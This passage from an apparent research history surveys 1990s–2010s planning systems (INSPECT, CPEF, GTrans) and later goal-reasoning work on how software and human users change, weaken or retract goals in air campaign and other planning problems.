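### Objectives that software could read

ACPT stored objectives as ordinary text. If a planner typed "Destroy petroleum distribution facilities before the 15th day of the campaign", the program kept the sentence but did not record which words gave the target and which gave the deadline. *A representation and library for objectives in air campaign plans* (Valente, Swartout and Gil, 1996) proposed a more structured form, based on discussions with the Checkmate officers. INSPECT and the other programs in the fourth feasibility demonstration needed this structure.

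Interpreting free English was too hard, and the officers didn't want to write objectives in a very different way. ISI's compromise was a case grammar, which breaks a sentence into a verb and the roles that other phrases play in relation to it. Case grammars had failed as a general method for understanding language, but Valente and colleagues found that air planners wrote in a regular style. They used fewer than 30 verbs, and each verb went with only certain kinds of object, so ISI could compile fairly complete lists of terms for the main roles. Two of the objectives they quote break down like this:

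| Part | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | Destroy | Gain |
| Object | Petroleum distribution facilities | Air superiority |
| Time | Before day 15 | – |
| Area | – | Western region |

An objective could also restrict the resources, for example to B-52s from a particular base. A new editor offered valid completions as the user typed but still accepted free text.

The work on the grammar made the officers think about how they wrote objectives. They concluded that "Conduct operations", which appeared often, should not be allowed, because almost everything in an air campaign counts as conducting operations.

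Many of these objectives are still actions. Prodigy could not have used them directly because it had to find operators to achieve its goals, whereas INSPECT only had to examine the objectives. The grammar also separates out parts of an objective that a goal transformation could change. For instance, moving the deadline from day 15 to day 20 would erode the first objective. ISI built the grammar for checking plans and exchanging them between tools, and left such changes to people.

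### Looking for flaws in a plan

Before building INSPECT, the ISI team offered the Checkmate officers six possible evaluation tools. The officers chose one that would check a plan for consistency. They thought that enforcing doctrine could become a quagmire, and that checking a plan against the rules of engagement would need information that was not readily available online.

The team had expected the officers to want help ranking targets, but the officers weren't sure that anyone could put the necessary knowledge into words. Many months later, the team learned from its sessions with them that a target's priority comes from the objectives it serves.

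A planner enters objectives in ACPT and then asks INSPECT for an evaluation. INSPECT returns a list of problems, each marked WARNING, CAUTION or NOTE, a convention that pilots already knew. The planner can read an explanation of each problem and some suggested fixes. The officers had asked for suggestions instead of definitive answers, so that planners would think about alternatives.

Some checks concern the structure of the plan. An objective with no parent has no stated purpose, and one with no children may be missing the tasks that would achieve it. Other checks concern timing or resources. For example, two objectives may have contradictory time restrictions, or none of the available aircraft may suit the mission.

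INSPECT also reports an "incoherent decomposition", in which a child objective covers its own parent. In an invented example, the parent "gain air superiority in the western region" has the child "gain air superiority". The child has no area restriction, so it applies to the whole theatre, including the western region. Achieving the child would achieve the parent, but it requires more work and doesn't show how to achieve the parent. INSPECT can detect this by comparing the two descriptions, because its knowledge base records which descriptions are more general than others. The planner might fix the flaw by swapping the two objectives, or by replacing the child with something more specific, such as destroying the radars in the western region.

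INSPECT's resource check can detect and report a shortage that might justify a goal transformation. Its suggested fixes could include rewording or dividing an objective, but the user has to make any change to the plan.

None of the INSPECT checks that Valente and colleagues list compares a plan with an earlier version. If a planner lowered an objective from four bridges to three and adjusted the tasks below it, the new plan could still be consistent, in which case these checks would not detect that the objective had become weaker.

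The main evidence for INSPECT is that it found unintentional errors in every plan the experts made. The experts had suggested the checks for novices and did not expect to fail them. This is a good sign that the tool caught mistakes people overlook in large plans. But Valente and colleagues don't say how many plans there were, how serious the errors were or how often INSPECT raised false alarms. The checks also enforce a particular planning method, so some of the "errors" may have been departures from its style that had no effect on the campaign.

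*On the Role of Humans in Enterprise Control Systems*, by Valente, Blythe and colleagues, describes a small 1999 user test of a related tool for adding new checks. Four army officers tried to add four checks to a program that evaluated ground battle plans, two with the tool and two without. With the tool, they added more checks, worked faster and made fewer errors. A fifth officer, who had no programming experience, succeeded after a 45-minute introduction. The result suggests that military users could maintain such a program themselves, but the test didn't measure whether INSPECT improved air campaigns.

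The Air Force saw INSPECT at its EFX-98 exercise, according to the project page *Research in Planning*. A later page, IKCAP's *An Air Campaign Planning Evaluation Aid*, describes funding to move INSPECT into the Joint Defense Planner, a tool that was to become part of a larger military system. This suggests that the sponsors were interested, but neither page reports how planners used INSPECT afterwards.

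### Breaking an objective into parts

INSPECT could only criticise objectives that someone had already written. The Strategy Development Assistant helped at an earlier step, when the planner needed to divide a broad objective. Russ and Valente write in *Capturing Assumptions Underlying Planning Decisions* that the assistant's main goal was to make planning faster. They also wanted to spare users from starting with a blank sheet of paper.

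The user selects an objective in the plan editor and asks for help. The assistant searches a library of templates, based on an outside expert's theory of air campaigns, for ones that suit the objective and the current situation. The user chooses a template and decides which of its sub-objectives to keep. The assistant adds these to the plan, where the user can still edit them.

Each suggestion depends on assumptions that the user can see. In one example, the objective is to defend friendly sea lanes. The assistant recommends a general defence against enemy attack because the enemy can damage such targets. It doesn't recommend a separate defence against attack from the sea, because its databases show no enemy naval forces within range.

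A tick beside each sub-objective shows the recommendation, and a separate box shows whether the plan will include it. In automatic mode, the box follows the recommendation. Clicking the box switches it to manual mode, where it keeps the user's choice even if the recommendation changes. The developers first showed who was in control with a small picture of a drawbridge. They liked the picture but replaced it with a menu because they found it too obscure.

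A user who disagrees can either override the recommendation or change the assumption behind it. Suppose the user expects enemy ships to arrive soon. Changing the assumption about naval forces makes the assistant recommend the defence against sea attack and records why the user wanted it. If the ships go elsewhere, the assistant can recommend removing that sub-objective. Overriding the recommendation would produce the same plan but wouldn't record the belief about the ships, so later news about them would be less useful.

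The assistant only proposes ways to divide the user's objective into smaller ones, and does not replace the objective itself. After it divides "defend the sea lanes", the plan still has to defend all of them. If the objective were replaced with "defend the northern sea lane", the plan could succeed even if the enemy closed every lane in the south. The assistant may later advise adding or removing a sub-objective because the world has changed. This resembles insertion or retraction, but the original objective stays in force and the user makes the decision.

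A poor decomposition can still weaken an objective in practice. If the user leaves out defence against sea attack while enemy ships are in range, the sea-lane objective stays in the plan without enough subobjectives to achieve it. Recording the assumption at least helps someone find the problem later.

Russ and Valente don't report an evaluation. They give no measurements of how much time the templates saved or how often users accepted the recommendations.

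### How CPEF monitored and repaired plans

CPEF did much more of the planning itself. According to Myers's *JFACC Continuous Planning and Execution* (2000), it could run automatically, but SRI designed it to take direction from users. Its planner, SIPE-2, started with a broad objective and replaced it with more specific tasks, level by level, until it reached the missions in an air tasking order. Users could guide its choices with advice, for example by telling it to use F-15Cs for patrols over airfields.

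The central component is the plan manager, which requests plans, checks for new information, tracks execution and decides when a plan needs repair. Pilots and other people carry out the missions, so the plan manager depends on reports, which may arrive late or not at all. If the plan puts one mission before another, the plan manager waits for the outcome of the earlier mission before it considers the later one.

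CPEF has three main kinds of monitor. Failure monitors respond to problems during execution, knowledge monitors check whether necessary information, such as a weather update, has arrived, and assumption monitors check facts that the plan relies on. CPEF creates assumption monitors automatically by collecting the conditions for each choice from SIPE-2's record of how it built the plan. It leaves out conditions that can't change, such as geography, and those that an earlier step in the plan will bring about. Depending on the condition, a monitor can alert the user, request a repair or start a standard procedure.

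Unlike Prodigy's monitors, these automatic ones don't cover options that the planner rejected, though a user could write extra monitors for such cases.

A failed mission doesn't always make CPEF repair the plan, because air planners often schedule more missions than they need. The system can treat several failures as one "aggregate failure", for example when the number of unsuccessful attacks on missile sites passes a threshold. In an "unattributable failure", every mission succeeds but the commander still judges the result inadequate. CPEF relies on people to identify unattributable failures.

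To repair a plan, SIPE-2 finds the task at the root of the problem, removes everything below it and tries to plan that task again. If that fails, it moves up to the parent task and repeats the process. The repairs are meant to be conservative, because redirecting people who are already carrying out the old plan can be disruptive.

This process can replace lower-level objectives while keeping the user's. For example, CPEF can protect a location from air attack in four ways: patrols over the location, patrols at the border, patrols near the enemy's airbases, or strikes that remove the threat beforehand. If one becomes impossible, the planner can try another. The intermediate goal changes, but the plan must still protect the same location, whereas erosion would relax that requirement.

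### The air-superiority demonstration

SRI set its final demonstration on an imaginary island called Cyberland, where enemy forces have launched a ground attack towards oil fields. The user's goal is to achieve air superiority on day 0 of the campaign's first phase, written `(AS PHASE-I D+0)`. The user advises CPEF to breach the enemy's air defences in the Sentani sector and to defend friendly locations with patrols along the border.

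SIPE-2 first replaces the goal with two others, gaining defensive and then offensive air superiority. The next level has three goals: defend against all threats, breach the air defences and extend air superiority. The user can inspect each level or let the planner finish on its own in about 30 seconds. The finished plan has 17 levels.

The user then changes the advice and asks for strikes on enemy runways, and CPEF revises the affected parts of the plan. The new version is more aggressive and uses sorties that could have supported the ground forces directly, but the user considers it less risky. The top-level goal is the same in both versions.

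The plan includes defending an aircraft carrier, the Kennedy, but assigns no mission to that task because there is no known threat. Before execution begins, intelligence reports place Exocet missiles at an airbase within range of the ship. An assumption monitor detects the change, and the plan manager requests a repair. About a minute later, SIPE-2 has added a protective air patrol, and the system installs the new plan automatically. Prodigy responded to a new river crossing in much the same way.

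During the simulated campaign, a report arrives that a pilot is down. CPEF starts a search-and-rescue mission and tracks it alongside the main plan. This is the nearest CPEF comes to inserting a goal, because rescuing the pilot is not a step towards air superiority. But a person had already written the monitor that responds to such reports and linked it to a standard procedure, so CPEF did not have to decide whether a rescue was worthwhile.

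The demonstrator then enters a command that declares the breach at Sentani unsuccessful. In the accompanying story, bad weather has prevented many aircraft from attacking there. When the plan manager reaches the step that verifies the breach, it lets the user ignore the problem, repair the plan automatically, or repair it with advice. The user chooses to give advice and asks for two breaches, the second in the neighbouring Rockatoon sector, where the weather is better. The repair takes several minutes.

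The option to ignore the problem lets a person continue with a goal unmet. Myers describes no repair in which CPEF itself proposes a weaker goal, although the goals have ratings that could be relaxed. The goal of defending against all threats is rated LOW and the goal of extending air superiority is rated MED, apparently for the level of threat that may remain. Changing LOW to MED would be an erosion, but CPEF only looks for new ways to meet the existing rating.

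People could change objectives during a campaign. In the scenario for an earlier demonstration, held in June 1998, intelligence suggests that new anti-aircraft missiles may be in the Sentani sector. The commander decides to attack the command and communication sites that would support them, and CPEF fits the missions into the current plan. SIPE-2's menu also had commands for adding and deleting goals.

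### The experiments SRI planned

Myers reports that CPEF could generate plans with several thousand nodes in less than a minute. The demonstrations show that its parts worked together, but not that the repairs were good. The demonstrator triggered the events by typing them in.

SRI had built a simulator called SIMFLEX for experiments. Users could set the rates at which missions succeeded, failed or returned no information, and CPEF recorded the failures and repairs. SRI intended to compare repair strategies by speed and by how well they prevented later failures. The JFACC programme ended early, in December 1998, and the team never ran these experiments.

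SIMFLEX would have been of limited use for judging military results. Myers describes it as "zero-fidelity" because it does not track the state of the simulated world. Missions succeed or fail at a rate the user sets, whatever has happened to the enemy's defences. The final report on the demonstration records the repair of the breach as a success, which probably means that CPEF produced a revised plan and could continue.

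CPEF's knowledge base also left out detailed resource requirements, because SRI had written it for an earlier system in which a separate scheduler handled them. The developers later wanted to add rough estimates so that the planner wouldn't produce strategies that needed more aircraft than were available. Without these estimates, CPEF could react to a failed mission or a new threat, but it had no direct way to detect the kind of shortage that makes a goal transformation useful.

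Connecting CPEF to other tools raised the same problem that ISI had met with ACPT. The JFACC programme's shared plan format stored actions and constraints as text strings. SIPE-2's goals had a clear internal structure, but translation turned them into text that only people could interpret, so CPEF could not pass part of a plan to INSPECT for checking. SRI, ISI and Carnegie Mellon began work on a common language for their own programs, with a first outline in autumn 1997, and hoped it would influence later versions of the shared format.

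## GTrans: giving the goal changes to the user

CPEF let users add and delete goals, but this was a small feature of a system that mostly repaired plans. In GTrans, Michael Cox and Chen Zhang made changing goals the user's main job. The user decided what the plan should achieve, and a planning program could still search for the actions to achieve it.

After his work with Veloso, Cox moved from Carnegie Mellon to Wright State University. His group there had its own version of Prodigy, called Prodigy/Agent, and by 2001 was using it for both goal transformations and mixed-initiative planning. Cox and Zhang (2005), in *Planning as Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, presented the new approach and tested it with users against a more conventional one. An article in *AI Magazine* followed in 2007.

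GTrans may have come out of a project that Wright State ran with the Air Force Institute of Technology and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The project's page, *Agent-Based Mixed-Initiative Collaboration*, describes a planned prototype and user interface for "a goal-centered approach" to planning. It doesn't mention GTrans, but the project's final report and the GTrans user manual have consecutive numbers among Wright State's 2002 technical reports.

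### Planning as moving goals

Most planning researchers think of planning as search. Cox and Zhang objected to showing the search to the user, which Prodigy's animated display had done, but not to a program using it.

They proposed that the user should see planning as moving goals through a "hyperspace", a space with many dimensions, until they are in balance with the available resources and the constraints of a changing environment. The user sets up goals on a visual display of the planning domain and "steers" them. The user can also assign resources to particular goals, shift a goal along one of its dimensions when conditions change, and alter the structure of an earlier plan.

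As a small invented example of the hyperspace, suppose a user wants to close two bridges, the highway bridge and the mill bridge. Destroying either bridge takes two flights of aircraft, while making it unusable for a few days takes one. The user can also drop either bridge from the plan. Each bridge therefore has three levels, and the table shows how many flights each combination needs.

| | Mill destroyed | Mill unusable | Mill dropped |
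|---|---|---|---|
| **Highway destroyed** | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Highway unusable** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Highway dropped** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each cell of this table represents a set of goals, and changing a goal means moving to another cell. The user starts in the top left cell, which requires four flights. With only three, the user has to change a goal, and the two cells marked 3 are the most demanding sets of goals that three flights can achieve.

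In general, suppose that goal *i* is at level *ℓᵢ* and needs *cᵢ*(*ℓᵢ*) flights. If *R* flights are available, the goals are affordable when

*c*₁(*ℓ*₁) + *c*₂(*ℓ*₂) + … + *c*ₙ(*ℓ*ₙ) ≤ *R*

By one simple definition, the goals are in balance if the available resources can achieve them all but could not if the user raised any one of them by one level. With two flights, three cells satisfy this definition: destroy only the highway bridge, destroy only the mill bridge, or make both unusable. There is usually more than one balance, so somebody has to choose one of them.

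Two bridges need only two dimensions, but ten bridges with three levels each would need ten dimensions and have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, too many for anyone to inspect. Steering makes this manageable because the user starts from the goals they want and changes one at a time.

The sum also leaves out many constraints. A flight might be free but unable to reach the mill bridge before dark, or two attacks might need the same tanker aircraft. So the system still needs a planner to find an actual sequence of actions before anyone can be sure that a combination of goals is possible.

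### From a failed goal to an accepted plan

The following session continues the invented example. It uses a map display and the kinds of control that Cox and Zhang describe, but the details are not from their system.

1. The user selects the highway bridge on the map and sets the goal `(destroyed highway)`, then does the same for the mill bridge. The user assigns flights A and B to the highway bridge and flights C and D to the mill bridge. The planner finds a plan.
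2. A commander takes flight D for another operation. The user runs the planner again, and it reports that it can't achieve `(destroyed mill)`.
3. The user tries moving flight B to the mill bridge. The planner can now destroy that bridge but fails on the highway bridge, so the user has only moved the shortage.
4. The user returns flight B to the highway bridge and shifts the mill goal from `destroyed` to `unusable`. The planner finds a plan for three flights.
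5. Before accepting it, the user remembers that enemy engineers have a depot beside the mill bridge and could repair minor damage overnight. The highway bridge is far from any depot. The user therefore makes `destroyed` the goal for the mill bridge and `unusable` the goal for the highway bridge, and moves flight B across.
6. The planner finds another plan with the same three flights, and the user accepts it.

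The change in step 4 is a generalization, which the 1998 planner might have selected by itself. The change in step 5 would have been harder for it. Both plans use three flights, close the two bridges by the end of the day, and are one step away from the original goals. A program would have no basis for preferring one to the other unless someone had entered the depot and its effect on repairs.

However, the system does not record the user's reason for the choice. If the engineers later move their depot to the highway bridge, nothing in the stored goals will prompt anyone to reconsider. The Strategy Development Assistant handled this better because users who disagreed with a recommendation could change the assumption behind it. A goal-steering interface could do the same by asking for a short reason whenever the user moves a goal, though users in a hurry might well leave it blank.

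### The same problem in a search interface

Suppose a second user has the same two bridges and three flights but works with a display of the planner's search. The goals are `(destroyed highway)` and `(destroyed mill)`. The operator for destroying a bridge needs two ready flights and uses them up for the day.

The user has to choose which of the two bridges to attack first and which of three possible pairs of flights to send (A and B, A and C, or B and C), which makes six options. All six leave one bridge standing and only one unused flight, which can't destroy it alone. An experienced user will notice this after one or two attempts, but someone less familiar with planning might try every option and still suspect that a cleverer choice would have worked.

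Even a user who understands the problem can't solve it from within the search, because every branch leads towards the same two goals and none represents settling for a damaged bridge. The user has to leave the search, rewrite one of the goals and start again. A goal-manipulation interface makes that change an ordinary part of planning.

The advantage is smaller when resources are plentiful. The planner had everything it needed to move the missile battery, for example, and the only difficulty was loading it before the aircraft left, which changing the goal would not solve. If the planner finds the right order by itself, the user of either interface has little to do. If it gets stuck on a bad path, a user who can see the search might redirect it, while one who can only change goals might give up on the forward airfield unnecessarily.

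The user could make a similar mistake when the planner's information is wrong. Suppose flight D is back at its base, but nobody has updated the record. A search display could show that the planner rejected the flight because it was listed as not ready, and the user could correct the record. If the interface reports only that the mill goal has failed, the user's easiest response is to lower the goal.

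Cox and Zhang say that users need not know the details of the underlying technology. In 1997, by contrast, Cox and Veloso wanted the display to show the planning process as well as the plan. The two aims are compatible if the interface hides the search but explains a failure in the user's own terms, such as "the mill bridge needs one more flight". Without that explanation, the user would have to guess which goal to change and by how much.

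### The user experiments

Cox and Zhang tested people's performance under both models of planning, search and goal manipulation. They found that "many users do better" with goal manipulation. Their 2007 article makes the same comparison as their 2005 publication and reports the finding in almost the same words, so the two are best treated as one line of evidence.

The abstracts don't give the number or background of the participants, the difficulty of the tasks or the size of the improvement. The result is still more informative than the claims for MI-CBP and JADE, because Cox and Zhang compared their approach with an alternative.

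Saying that "many users" did better does not mean that users did better on average. Suppose 20 people try both interfaces, and 12 of them score 10 points higher with goal manipulation while the other 8 score 15 points lower. Most people have done better, but the average is unchanged because the gains and losses both total 120 points. Then it would make more sense to offer both interfaces than to replace one with the other.

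Which plan counts as "better" also depends on the scoring. As with the 1998 planner, fair scoring has to compare every plan with the original request. In the bridge example, an experimenter might give one point for a destroyed bridge and half a point for an unusable one, with a maximum of two points.

On this scale, the user who steers the goals gets 1.5 points, or 75%. A search user who destroys one bridge and leaves the third flight idle gets one point, or 50%. The first user achieves more, since both bridges are closed, but only because that user was free to use the last flight for a lesser goal. If the search user could also ask for a bridge to be made unusable, both could reach 75%.

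Cox and Zhang's goal manipulation model hides the search, gives the user a visual display, and lets the user change the goals. Comparing the two models as wholes can't determine how much each of these changes contributed. An experimenter could separate their effects with four groups, giving each model's display to one group that can change the goals and one that can't. If both groups with changeable goals did well, the freedom to change goals would matter most. If both groups with the visual display did well, the main benefit would come from not having to follow the search.

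Varying the number of flights would also help. If the advantage appeared even when there were flights to spare, that would suggest that the display caused it. An advantage that appeared only when flights were short would be much better evidence for the idea of steering.

### Human control of the new goals

A person took part in the planning in both of the models that Cox and Zhang compared. Their result therefore suggests that many people can work with goals and resources more successfully than with a search, but it doesn't show that people choose better goals than a program would. Testing that would take an experiment in which GTrans users and an automatic planner like the one from 1998 worked on the same shortages.

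An automatic planner could choose faster and more consistently if the best choice followed from numbers in its database, such as the capacity of each bridge. A person would probably do better when the choice depended on something nobody had entered, like the engineers' depot.

*Seven Aspects of Mixed-Initiative Reasoning* (Tecuci, Boicu and Cox, 2007) treats control and evaluation as separate aspects of systems that combine human and machine reasoning. The distinction is useful here because giving a person control can be justified even if the plans are no better. A commander can ask the user why the highway bridge is still repairable, and the user is responsible for the answer. When the 1998 planner changed a goal by itself, the person closest to being responsible was whoever had written its hierarchies.

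Although the user approves each goal change in GTrans, the developers decide which changes are easy to make. A user can change a goal only along the dimensions that the system provides. The user can't ask for a level between `destroyed` and `unusable` if nobody has defined one, and may never think of attacking the junction behind a bridge instead of the bridge itself if the junction isn't on the display.

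### Would professional planners benefit?

Cox and Zhang don't identify the users as military planners in their summary of the result, so it would be risky to apply it to an air component's staff. Professional knowledge could affect the comparison in either direction. An experienced planner might see at once that three flights can't destroy two bridges, and would then waste less time in a search interface than a novice. But that planner would also be better at judging which goal to lower, which is the skill that goal manipulation requires.

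It is also hard to predict what military users will find easy. Reusing old plans puzzled many of JADE's users, though it had sounded as natural as steering goals on a display does.

Scale is another difficulty, because in a full air campaign plan the hard part may be finding the right goal to change. Lowering one objective could free aircraft for twenty others, or it could undermine an objective three levels above it. The display would have to show these connections without overwhelming the user. The page for Wright State's project with the Air Force describes giving each person "just the right amount of information" as one of the most difficult tasks in team planning.

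A professional planner may also lack the authority to change the goal. A participant in an experiment can lower a goal and carry on, but on a military staff the goal may belong to the commander, in which case an officer can only propose changing it from `destroyed` to `unusable`. A version of GTrans for such a staff would need to distinguish goals the user can change freely from those that need a superior's consent to change.

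## What later research on goal reasoning took from this work

In GTrans, people changed the goals, but Cox later returned to software that changes them by itself. In 2016 and 2017, he and colleagues including Dustin Dannenhauer restated the 1998 idea in a form that didn't depend on Prodigy or air campaigns. By then the idea was part of a research area called goal reasoning, which studies agents that form, select, change and drop their own goals.

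### A function that returns a goal

A planner takes a state and a goal and returns a plan. Cox and his colleagues put another function, β, in front of it. This one takes a state *s* and a goal *g* and returns a goal:

β(*s*, *g*) → *g*′

The agent gets *g*′ by applying suitable transformations to *g*. If it has no goal yet, β can create one from the state alone, so the same notation covers both forming and changing a goal.

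The example is a tower of four blocks, with D at the bottom, then A, C and B. To make the tower sturdy, the agent starts with the goals `stable-on(A,D)`, `stable-on(C,A)` and `stable-on(B,C)`. Each needs a piece of mortar, but only one piece is left. In the agent's hierarchy of predicates, `on` is the parent of `stable-on`, so the agent can generalize two of the goals. Its goals become `on(A,D)`, `on(C,A)` and `stable-on(B,C)`, which it can achieve with one piece of mortar.

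The agent earns a point for each block in a tower and another for each mortared joint. By this rule, the four-block tower would earn these scores:

| Pieces of mortar | Joints in the new goal | Score with goal change | Score with a fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 mortared | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 mortared, 1 plain | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 mortared, 2 plain | 5 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 plain | 4 | 0 |

Cox and his colleagues found the same pattern in 260 runs with varying amounts of mortar and numbers of goals. Changing goals made no difference when there was enough mortar and raised the score when there wasn't.

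The fixed-goal agent scores zero when it can't find a complete plan, because it then does nothing. A fairer comparison would be with an agent that achieves as much of its goal as it can. With one piece of mortar, that agent would join two blocks and leave the others on the table, because stacking them without mortar doesn't achieve `stable-on`. Generalizing the goal changes the actions here and gets the tower built, but in the bridge example, eroding the goal from four bridges to three might not change the actions at all.

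Cox and Dannenhauer wrote in 2016 that they had set out to show the same trend as the 1998 experiment in a different domain, so that experiment probably also compared changing goals with fixed ones as resources ran short. Their agent used the SHOP planner, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on how Prodigy searches.

The restatement still leaves out how an agent should choose between changing its plan and changing its goal. An agent that runs out of mortar could lower its goal, or keep the goal and look for more mortar. Cox and his colleagues described this choice as hard and did not address it. They also warned that an agent could retract every goal and then satisfy the empty set of goals by doing nothing.

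### The other things an agent does with goals

Changing a goal is a small part of goal reasoning. Aha (2018) summarises his group's research in *Goal Reasoning* and describes a "goal lifecycle" that the group used in its agents. The table applies a simplified version of this lifecycle to an invented river-crossing goal.

| Step | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formulate | Creates a goal and its constraints | Close the river by nightfall |
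| Select | Chooses which goals to pursue now | Close the river before attacking the depot |
| Expand | Generates possible plans | Strike four bridges, or two bridges and a junction |
| Commit | Picks one plan | Strike four bridges |
| Dispatch | Starts the plan and sets the standard for judging it | Expect two bridges down by noon |
| Monitor | Compares events with expectations | Only one bridge is down at noon |
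| Resolve | Continues, repairs the plan, finds another, or postpones or reformulates the goal | Settle for three bridges |

A goal transformation would fit in the last step, as one of several possible responses. Cox and his colleagues also listed delegation, which isn't a step in Aha's lifecycle. In delegation, an agent gives a goal to another agent. For example, an air staff might ask the army to capture a bridge that the air staff's own aircraft can't reach.

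One of Aha's applications shows the difference between switching goals and transforming one. His group gave an unmanned underwater vehicle the goal of surveying an area of Chesapeake Bay. When the vehicle detected simulated sonar pings from a hostile vessel, it formed a more urgent goal of retreating to a safe point. Once the pings stopped, it went back and finished the survey. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and all six trials in the water. The vehicle postponed the survey goal without changing it, whereas a goal transformation might have reduced the area to survey.

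Aha says Cox's 2007 work on agents that generate their own goals directly inspired his group. Near the end of his article, he discusses transforming unachievable goals as future research and cites the 2017 restatement. An agent would have to learn when to transform a goal and which transformation to use, and Aha notes that researchers had paid less attention to this than to learning to select goals. Judging by the article, Aha's group had taken up Cox's ideas about creating goals more readily than his ideas about changing them.

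Aha also asks whether an agent that can't process a goal could pursue a more specific version that still satisfies the operator's intent. Such a change would be safe, but it wouldn't help much in a shortage, when the agent usually needs a less demanding goal.

Most agents in this field follow a human operator's commands. They consider other goals only when they are operating fully autonomously, such as when the operator is out of contact, and even then the operator's intent limits them. An underwater vehicle may be out of contact for weeks, so it has a much greater need to change its own goals than a planning program at a headquarters where officers are present. Aha still calls goal reasoning "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained" and wants guarantees that an agent's changes will match its commanders' intent.

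### Keeping a record of the original goal

*The Problem with Problems* (Cox, 2020) cites the 1998 paper as an example of goal change. Cox objects that the usual definition of a planning problem leaves out why anyone wants the goal, so the decision to change the goal stays with a human.

Cox compares two goals from the blocks domain. In one, the planner has to put block A on block B for no stated reason, so all it can do is keep stacking. In the other, it has to put a triangular block on top of a house to keep the rain out, so it could consider another way to keep the house dry, or drop the goal if nobody was going to use the house.

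His proposed definition includes the agent's history and an explanation that links the current state to the new goal. It also includes a "goal trajectory", a list of the goals the agent has had and the states in which it adopted them. In the bridge example, the list would be:

⟨(four flights ready, four bridges down), (three flights ready, three bridges down)⟩

If the missing flight returned, the planner could look up the original goal in the trajectory and restore it. Someone would still have to write the rule for restoring it, since the trajectory only stores information.

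Cox illustrates the definition with a simulated underwater vehicle that has to clear mines from two areas. On its way to the first area, it finds an unexpected mine outside the shipping lane. It explains the mine as the work of an enemy vessel, but the mine doesn't threaten friendly ships, so the vehicle adds only the goal of avoiding it. Later it makes an almost identical discovery inside the lane, but its explanation this time leads it to add the goal of clearing the mine.

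In both cases the vehicle adds a goal and keeps its existing ones. The example therefore shows how an explanation can justify adding a goal, but not whether it can justify weakening an existing one. Cox presents the paper as a challenge to other researchers and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

### Goal reasoning as ordinary planning

Some planning researchers doubt that goal reasoning needs a separate component. In 2013, Klenk, Molineaux and Aha reported that an agent with a goal reasoner did better in strategy games than one that only replanned for its initial goal. Paredes and Ruml replied in a 2017 workshop paper, *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, that a suitable planner could handle the same kinds of situation without a goal reasoner.

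They built a small game in which a harvester collects food on a grid. A delivery earns 50 points, each move costs 1, and meeting an enemy costs 10. The planner doesn't have a list of goals, only the aim of earning as many points as possible. It repeats these steps:

1. Imagine several complete worlds that fit what it has observed so far, with hidden food and enemies in particular places.
2. For each action it could take now, find the best plan that starts with that action in each imagined world.
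3. Average the results, and take the action with the best average.
4. Observe what happens, and begin again.

In one test, the harvester set off for food in a corner, found two obstacles blocking every route, and turned back to collect the other food on the map. In Cox's terms, it had retracted one goal and kept another, but the program had no rule for retracting goals. The harvester turned back because no plan for reaching the food in the corner could earn more points. In another test, the planner sent a defender with the harvester before it had seen the enemy, because it had already accounted for where the enemy might be.

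These tests give limited support for a general conclusion. Paredes and Ruml ran ten versions of the escort problem but only one of each of the other problems, and they didn't compare their planner with the 2013 agent. They also gave their planner a correct model of how the enemy moves. They showed that behaviour resembling goal change can come from maximising a reward, but not that their planner performs as well as a goal reasoner.

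For larger problems, they suggest using several planners at different levels of detail. A high-level planner might choose the action "treat the wounded", which a lower-level planner would take as its goal. They present this as speculation, but CPEF already repaired plans in a similar way. When one method of protecting a location failed, its planner replaced the intermediate goal and kept the user's goal.

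Many goal changes can be seen as plan changes one level up. Suppose a planner has the goal of bringing down four bridges. If it blocks the road junction instead of bringing down two of the bridges, it has changed its goal. For a planner with the goal of cutting the enemy's supplies, blocking the junction is just part of a better plan. This is a strong argument against treating goal change as fundamentally new, and the strategies-to-tasks chain contains the levels this argument requires. But Cox and Veloso's method is useful precisely when the software has only the lower-level goal.

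### Choosing goals by value and cost

Over-subscription planning is another way to deal with too many goals. Aha describes it as planning in which the program must reason about which of several conflicting goals to pursue. A common way to make the choice is to give each goal a value and look for the set *G*′ that maximises

(total value of the goals in *G*′) − (cost of achieving them)

Suppose the value of bringing down each bridge is its capacity in vehicles per hour, and each flight costs 150 on the same scale. The four bridges then have these net values:

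| Bridge | Value | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Mill | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Town | 200 | 150 | 50 |
| Farm | 100 | 150 | −50 |

The planner attacks the highway, mill and town bridges when it has three flights, and only the highway bridge when it has one. This approach handles goal retraction well and, unlike a list of transformations, ranks the options. Even with a fourth flight available, it does not attack the farm bridge, whereas a planner with the fixed goal of bringing down all four bridges would.

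The method can also handle generalization if someone lists "mill bridge destroyed" and "mill bridge unusable" as alternative goals with different values. The junction is harder to handle because blocking it makes attacks on the mill and town bridges less valuable. Adding up separate values would count the same traffic twice, so the planner would need a value for the combination.

Goal transformations require less information at the start than over-subscription planning does. One link between `destroyed` and `unusable` covers every bridge, and nobody has to assign a value to a bridge. This matters in an air campaign, since even the Checkmate officers had doubted that anyone could spell out how to rank targets. If people can state the values, over-subscription planning is probably better for deciding which goals to drop.

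### The case for a separate theory

Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues explicitly respond to Paredes and Ruml in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*. They begin with eight standard assumptions of classical planning, such as that the world is finite, the agent has complete knowledge of it, and actions have predictable results. They then add that the planner's goal does not change, an assumption planning researchers had usually left unstated. They argue that dropping this assumption is what separates goal reasoning from planning.

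Earlier studies had usually dropped several assumptions at once, so their agents faced hidden enemies and changing goals in the same test. An agent might then succeed because it handled uncertainty well, as the harvester did. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues separate uncertainty from goal change with an adventure game. The player can see everything relevant, each action has a definite result, and nothing moves until the player acts, but another character can still give the player a new goal by asking them to fetch an object.

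They represent a goal change *r* in much the same way as a planning operator, with preconditions, goals to add and goals to delete. If the preconditions hold, the new set of goals is

(*g* without the goals that *r* deletes) together with the goals that *r* adds

Otherwise *g* stays the same. In the tower example, the preconditions could be that `stable-on(C,A)` is a goal and that no mortar is left. The change would replace `stable-on(C,A)` with `on(C,A)`. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues cite the 2017 restatement for the types of change they want to represent, but not the 1998 paper, so the idea reached them through the later version, which leaves out the air campaign.

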